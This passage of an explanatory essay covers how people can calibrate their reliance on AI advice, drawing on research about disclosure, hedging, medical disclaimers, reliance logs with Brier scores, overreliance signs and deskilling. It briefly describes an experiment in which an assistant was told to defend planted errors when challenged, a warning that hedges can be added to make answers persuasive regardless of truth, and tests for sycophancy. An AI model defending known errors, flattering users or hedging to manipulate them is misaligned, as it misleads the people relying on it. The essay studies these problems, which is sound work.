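Besides causing wasted checks, warnings can lead users to overlook errors in unmarked text. Several participants said they had stopped reading that text carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Users could use one check in five on a randomly chosen unmarked sentence. If they keep finding errors, the tool is missing too many.

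### Advisors who disclose a conflict of interest

An advisor may also warn that they have something to gain, but experiments with human advisors show that this warning can leave the listener worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisors earned more when the other person's estimate was higher. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisors exaggerated more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

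Suppose an advisor would normally inflate a figure by £20. After disclosing a conflict of interest, the advisor inflates it by £60 and the client subtracts £30. The client's estimate is now £30 too high instead of £20, despite the warning. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that when an advisor disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Once an advisor has said "I earn a commission if you choose this one", refusing can look like an accusation, or like denying the advisor a favour. The pressure eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

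These harms don't always appear. The title of Ismayilov and Potters's 2013 experiment sums up its result: *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure helped when advisors could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, because many then avoided one. So a disclosure rule seems to do more good by leading advisors to avoid conflicts than by leaving clients to correct for conflicts that advisors can't avoid.

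It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home can usually decide in private and has nobody to offend, so the pressure to comply should be weaker. The greater worry is that users may discount the advice too little. If an assistant discloses that its developer earns a fee from one of three mortgages, the user still has to guess how far the fee has shifted the recommendation. Getting the same comparison from an assistant whose developer earns nothing from any of the mortgages would be easier.

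### When an admission makes advice more persuasive

An advisor who admits a weakness may seem more honest, and people might then follow the rest of the advice more readily. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could add expressions of uncertainty to an AI's answers to make them more persuasive, whether or not the answers are true. They cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that the most persuasive hedges are those that suggest something is likely, such as "probably", or use the first person, such as "I feel like". First-person wording also made Kim and colleagues' warnings more effective, so it may strengthen any message.

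Most participants in that experiment thought the AI hedged because it couldn't answer the question well, but a few suspected it was trying to seem thoughtful or avoid blame. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again than people who saw none, but considered it about as trustworthy.

The experiment provides at most weak evidence that admitting doubt about some answers makes the others more convincing, and it wasn't designed to test this. People agreed with about 80% of the unhedged answers in the first-person group and 85% in the impersonal group, compared with 81% among people who never saw a hedge.

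There is better evidence about a related signal, an advisor's trust in other people. In *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025), advisors first played a game in which they had 10 points and could send a stranger either all 10 or only 1. The stranger received three times that amount and could later return any amount, so sending all 10 showed trust. The stranger then made a series of estimates with that advisor's help.

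The advisor's choice in the game was not evidence of how well the advisor could estimate. Yet in the first experiment, when people disagreed with their advisor about which of two colours filled more of a grid, they switched to the advisor's answer 62.5% of the time if the advisor had trusted them in the game and 37.6% of the time if not.

A later experiment with 404 people tested whether trusting advisors improved people's reliance on advice. Participants saw 10 numbers from a set of 100 and estimated the average of the whole set. Their advisor had seen either 20 numbers or 5. Haran and Weisel calculated that people should move their estimates 72% of the way towards the advice based on 20 numbers and 31% of the way towards the advice based on 5. In both cases, participants moved further when the advisor was trusting. This brought them closer to the ideal when the advice was good but took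 them well past it when the advice was poor. They also thought that trusting advisors had been accurate more often, although the advice was identical.

The effect didn't depend entirely on gratitude. In a third experiment, with 609 people, participants moved 65% of the way towards an advisor who had trusted them and 45% of the way towards one who hadn't. When they had only watched the advisor trust or distrust somebody else, they moved 62% and 51% of the way.

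These advisors were people who showed trust by risking points that might be worth money, and they didn't admit any weakness. A chatbot risks nothing by writing "You know your situation best, so use your own judgement," and users may discount it for that reason. But the sentence is both a warning and an expression of trust, so it could plausibly make people follow the advice more closely. Users who feel better about the advice after reading such a sentence can ask whether they learned anything about the advice from it.

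An admission is evidence that an advisor is trustworthy only if a less trustworthy advisor would have been less likely to make it. Suppose an assistant recommends a laptop and mentions that the lid shows fingerprints. A salesman paid on commission would admit the same thing, because it would hardly affect the sale. An admission that a cheaper laptop would do everything the user asked for is much better evidence, because it could cost the salesman his commission.

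### What developers promise and what their models do

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic sets aims that go well beyond warning users about mistakes. It wants people's trust in AI to respond to whether that trust is warranted, and it wants Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as Claude has. Anthropic also accepts that people will depend on Claude for some things, as long as they would endorse that dependence on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

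In the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The models are also not supposed to steer users towards an agenda of their own.

Both documents therefore reject the idea that more warnings are always better. OpenAI's rule also fits the math of when checking an answer is worthwhile. If a warning raises the user's estimate of the chance of error from 5% to 6%, and the user wouldn't check in either case, the warning is of little use. But both documents describe intended behavior, and only measurements can show how closely the models follow it.

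Medical disclaimers tell users that the AI is not a doctor or that they should see one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models included them. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written medical questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for medical images.

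This may not be a loss, since a routine disclaimer doesn't show a patient which answers to doubt, and models have become better at medical questions over the same period. But a disclaimer can prompt people to check, as Kim and colleagues' hedges seem to have done, and a phone call to a pharmacist could prevent serious harm from a wrong answer about a drug dose. Ideally, models would drop routine disclaimers and keep specific ones for risky or doubtful answers. At a rate of 1%, very few answers can carry such a warning, and the count doesn't show whether the remaining disclaimers are on the answers that most need them.

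### Writing a useful warning

Suppose the freelancer's assistant tells her she can deduct the cost of a course, and adds, "Please verify important information." She already knew the assistant could be wrong, and she still doesn't know whether this answer is riskier than usual or what to read to check it.

The AI could instead have written: "I'm unsure whether the rule on training costs changed this year. About one in five of my answers on recently changed rules is wrong. The current rule is in the tax authority's guidance on training, in the part about new skills." This warning identifies the rule in doubt, so she doesn't have to distrust the rest of the answer. The error rate shows her how much to doubt that rule, which "I'm not sure" does not, and she can check the rule herself in the guidance.

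The number in the warning can change what she does. With £200 at stake, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth £8 at the usual 5% chance of error, but £32 at one in five. If reading the guidance takes half an hour, which she values at £15, it is worth reading only at the higher chance of error. But if the assistant has no record to support "one in five", the figure is only another statement of confidence, and she should correct it in the same way.

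None of these experiments compared a warning like this with a plain disclaimer, so the case for it depends on combining their results. U-Lens comes closest. It showed people what to doubt and how to look into it, and they wasted far fewer checks. Users whose assistant gives only a general disclaimer can ask which claim it is least sure of, how often it is wrong about that sort of claim, and where to check it.

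## Checking whether one's reliance is right

An assistant can seldom give a reliable error rate for its own answers, but a user can work one out by keeping a log. The user can also use the log to check whether their own answers get better or worse after they hear the advice.

### Keeping a log

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before asking the AI, write down the question, an answer and a credence. "Will this client pay on time?" is too vague to score later, but "Will the payment arrive by 30 June?" is not.
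2. Put the question to the AI without revealing that answer, in the same words each time. Record its answer, its stated confidence and which version of the system gave it.
3. Make the decision, and record the final answer and credence. Note any check made along the way.
4. When the outcome is known, score all three answers.
5. Sort the results by subject, and by whether the user and the AI agreed at first.

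People tend to skip the first step, but without it nobody can separate what the user knew from what the AI added. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a similar rule for fact-checking experiments. In one condition, people see the evidence and must commit to a judgement before they see the AI's verdict, because seeing the verdict first can anchor their judgement.

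The user should also decide in advance which questions go into the log, such as every third one. Otherwise they will mostly record the memorable successes and failures. An organisation can directly test whether the AI helps by having staff handle a random half of its cases without it.

Here are ten entries from the freelancer's log, five about tax and five about whether a client will pay by a certain date. Each percentage is the chance that the answer is yes, so if the AI is 90% sure of "no", she writes 10%.

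| | Subject | Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax | 60% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | Tax | 70% | 20% | 40% | No |
| 3 | Tax | 80% | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 4 | Tax | 40% | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| 5 | Tax | 30% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 6 | Client | 80% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| 7 | Client | 20% | 70% | 60% | No |
| 8 | Client | 90% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| 9 | Client | 30% | 80% | 60% | No |
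| 10 | Client | 70% | 80% | 80% | No |

These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Her first answers | AI's answers | Her final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.207 |
| Tax | 0.228 | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Clients | 0.134 | 0.460 | 0.346 |
| Agreed at first | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| Disagreed at first | 0.204 | 0.334 | 0.266 |

Overall, her answers got slightly worse after she heard the advice. The advice greatly improved her answers about tax but spoiled her answers about clients. In five entries, she and the AI started on opposite sides of 50%, and she switched to the AI's side every time. The AI was right in the two entries about tax and wrong in the three about clients.

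If she had adopted the AI's figures on tax and kept her own on clients, she would have scored 0.075. So she relied on the AI too much about clients and too little about tax, where its answers were much better than hers but she moved only part of the way towards them. Entry 10 is a different kind of failure, because she and the AI both expected the client to pay, so comparing their answers gave her no warning.

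### How little ten entries prove

If the client in entry 9 had paid on time, the AI would have scored 0.178, her final answers 0.187 and her first answers 0.221, reversing the whole ranking. Five correct answers about tax also don't establish that the AI is reliable on the subject, since a system that is right only 60% of the time would get five in a row right about 8% of the time.

The number of cases needed to tell two hit rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

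n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each group. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. For hit rates of 80% and 90%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 |
| 70% and 90% | About 60 |
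| 80% and 90% | About 200 |
| 85% and 90% | About 680 |

The groups might be two subjects, or the same subject before and after an update. Some comparisons need fewer cases. Testing one system against a fixed rate, such as a developer's claim of 90%, takes about 85 cases if the true rate is 80%. Comparing the user with the AI on the same questions takes about 200 questions if their errors are independent, and only the 50 or so on which they disagree affect the result.

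One person logging five entries a week would need about a year and a half to collect 400. Twenty employees logging at the same pace would need four weeks, but if ten of them ask the AI the same question, the firm learns little more than it would from one of them.

A fairly firm conclusion requires these numbers, but a low-risk change doesn't require a firm conclusion. The freelancer loses very little by predicting her clients' payments herself for a few months while she keeps logging. She would need far more evidence before dismissing her accountant.

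### When outcomes come late or never

Some outcomes take years, and some questions never get an answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that overreliance is hardest to detect in life choices, creative work and ethical judgements, which have no clear standard for a correct answer, and that it may matter more there. If the outcome is only delayed, the user can log an earlier one, such as next quarter's house prices instead of next year's. If no outcome will ever settle the question, the user can turn to three other checks.

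**Known-answer questions.** The user mixes in questions whose answers they already know. This works even for advice about their own thinking. To test whether an assistant can judge how reliable his forecasts are, Tom can give it an invented log in which exactly 70% of the forecasts he made with 90% confidence came true. To test whether it can find mistakes in his reasoning, he can write 20 short arguments and plant a mistake in ten of them.

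The ten sound arguments are essential. Suppose the assistant finds nine of the ten planted mistakes but also reports a mistake in four of the ten sound arguments. Its criticism then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If Tom thinks there is a 20% chance that his real argument contains a mistake, the assistant's criticism should raise that to only 36%.

**Independent second opinions.** A second opinion can reveal a disagreement but can't settle who is right. With three advisors whose mistakes are independent, a user can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose the freelancer, the AI and her accountant each answer several hundred yes-or-no questions. She and the AI agree on 62%, she and the accountant on 66%, and the AI and the accountant on 74%.

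Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48. If mistakes are independent, each of these is the product of two advisors' scores, where a score is twice the advisor's accuracy minus 1. The AI's score is a factor of 0.24 and 0.48 but not of 0.32, so its square is 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36. Its score is therefore 0.6 and its accuracy is 80%. The method assumes that all three advisors do better than chance. It fails if two of them share mistakes, as two chatbots trained on much the same text may well, because it counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

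You can test an assistant for sycophancy by asking it the same question in two conversations, claiming to believe "yes" in one and "no" in the other. This also gives a minimum error rate. If the assistant contradicts itself on 12 of 50 questions, at least 12 of its 100 answers are wrong. The true number may be much higher, since an answer that stays the same can be wrong both times.

This may be the only usable check on claims about where a belief came from, such as the claim that Tom's belief came from his upbringing. It can show that such an explanation is worthless, but not that it is true.

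### What overreliance looks like from outside

A log depends on the user's honesty and patience, so researchers have looked for signs of overreliance in people's behaviour. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people an assistant based on GPT-4 and three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the assistant's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told it to defend them if challenged. They then measured how far the errors affected each person's final work.

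Software recorded every click, scroll and paste. Five patterns were linked to how much people overrelied:

- **Copying.** On the trip, people who overrelied most pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those who overrelied least pasted one to three times and often revised the text.
- **Reading the task.** Some people began by reading the task closely before they turned to the AI. This pattern never appeared among those who overrelied most.
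- **Going back.** In the ranking task, people who overrelied most returned to the AI's answer for each item. The others read its answer first and then did the ranking on their own.
- **Editing.** On the summary, people who overrelied most scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted in a long block. The others changed particular words and sentences.
- **Doubting.** Nine people in the high-overreliance group for the ranking task paused, apparently in doubt, and then put their doubts to the AI. One reported that "it convinced me".

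The last pattern is the most useful for users to know about, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong and then asked the same AI that had made the error. Someone who doubts an AI's answer should check it elsewhere.

The experiment can't show that any of these habits causes overreliance. People had 15 minutes for each task, and some may have copied to save time. The researchers also say they have too little data to predict who will overrely. The design can't detect underreliance because they scored only the influence of planted errors, so someone who ignored the assistant completely would have looked ideal on the summary and the trip. Pasting a paragraph may also be sensible when the AI is nearly always right.

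Records of real conversations show how people respond to AI advice outside an experiment, but they don't come with correct answers to check the advice against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In about 369,000 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies.

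This scrutiny was very uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those seeking technical help and 5% of those seeking help with writing. Users also had little to inspect. About 32% of the AI's answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals made many mistakes, but even after a rough correction they were about 16 times as common as web addresses.

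Biswas and Lin don't know which answers were wrong, so the 28.7% is neither reassuring nor alarming. They also can't see when a user looks something up in another tab, so someone who does that and then carries on counts as accepting the answer. Someone who only types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the same system answers the question. An AI model sorted the users' replies, and nobody has measured how many checks it missed.

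Some people leave the whole judgement to the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead a user to believe something false, to adopt the AI's value judgements, or to let it make personal decisions that should reflect the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

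In the worst cases, users asked the AI what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it, and one summary of their remarks includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

People gave a thumbs up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings fell below average when people came to regret a message they had sent or some other step they had taken. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on reliance, because someone who doesn't know they were misled has no reason to complain.

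Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they saw individual conversations, not what people did afterward. Regret appears in the data only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. The findings cover one company's product, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. They also stress that deferring to an advisor is not a problem in itself.

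### Misjudging one's own performance

People would have less need for a log if they could tell how well they were doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They scored about 3 points above the test's norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. This suggests that people can get better results with AI and still misjudge how good those results are. It doesn't establish that the AI made them more overconfident, because people often overrate themselves without AI too.

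People also seem to misjudge how often they turn to AI and what they gain from it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants used AI on more tasks than people's stated preferences had predicted, and that the gap was larger for easy tasks. It found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

A good score with an AI's help is also a poor guide to how someone would do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. For those who had asked for help, predictions of their later performance based on their scores with the AI were too high. Students may not notice the difference themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an earlier study in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in an exam without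 it, but didn't realise this. In the paper's own experiment, feedback on how learners were using AI led them to hand less of the work to it, which is one reason to keep a log.

### Whether unaided skill declines

The strongest evidence that AI help can harm later performance comes from three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). Some participants had GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, then lost access without warning. Everyone then tried three more problems alone.

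| | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems in the first and third experiments, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance.

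How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways. Everyone took the final test within minutes of losing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

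Trattner explains why such results don't show a loss of skill. People who practise alone may learn more than people who practise with an AI, even if neither group gets worse. To distinguish less learning from lost skill, a study needs to test people later on new questions, and compare those who practised with an AI both with those who practised alone and with those who didn't practise at all.

The studies he reviews have mixed results. Bastani and colleagues found that school students who practised maths with unrestricted AI did worse without it than students who had never had it, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Karny and colleagues found that AI improved people's decisions while they had it, but detected no loss of skill or lasting benefit afterwards. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people later performed better on their own if the AI's explanations had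 contrasted its choice with an alternative than if they had covered only its choice.

The best-known evidence from working life is about colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, before and after their clinics introduced an AI that detects polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. The drop is worrying if the AI caused it.

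Critics doubt that using the AI made the doctors worse at finding adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to use the AI. The study justifies running better ones, but it is weak evidence that experienced professionals lose their skills within months.

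A user can watch for a decline in accuracy in the first column of the log, which records their answers before they see any advice. But writing those answers is practice, so a person who logs every question may keep a skill they would otherwise lose. The user also needs about 200 answers from each period to tell whether a fall from 90% to 80% correct is more than luck.

### Signs to look for in a log

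The freelancer's ten entries show signs of both kinds of mistake, and a longer log would make it clearer which signs are real. Each sign calls for a different change.

| Sign in the log | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers score worse than first answers on a subject | Overreliance | Decide those questions alone, and use the AI only to find facts |
| The user switches to the AI's answer as often when it is wrong as when it is right | Overreliance in the wrong cases | Settle disagreements with a source outside the AI |
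| Confidence jumps when the AI agrees, but many of the agreed answers fail | Overreliance on agreement | Keep one's own view hidden, and look for a mistake both might share |
| First answers become blank or careless, or get worse over several months | Possible loss of practice | Answer a fixed share of questions without the AI, and ask it for hints before answers |
| Final answers score worse than the AI's on a subject, mostly where the user overruled it | Underreliance | Follow the AI on that subject unless it lacks a relevant fact |
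| Credence barely moves after advice from an AI with a much better score | Underreliance | Move further towards its figure |
| Checks on low-stakes answers almost never find an error | Too much checking | Check only when the expected saving exceeds the cost |

First answers can also get worse because the questions have become harder. This is the likelier explanation if the AI's score on the same questions has worsened too.

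Users should judge any change on new entries. The worst subject score in a short log is probably due partly to bad luck, so that subject's score will tend to improve in the next batch even if the user changes nothing.
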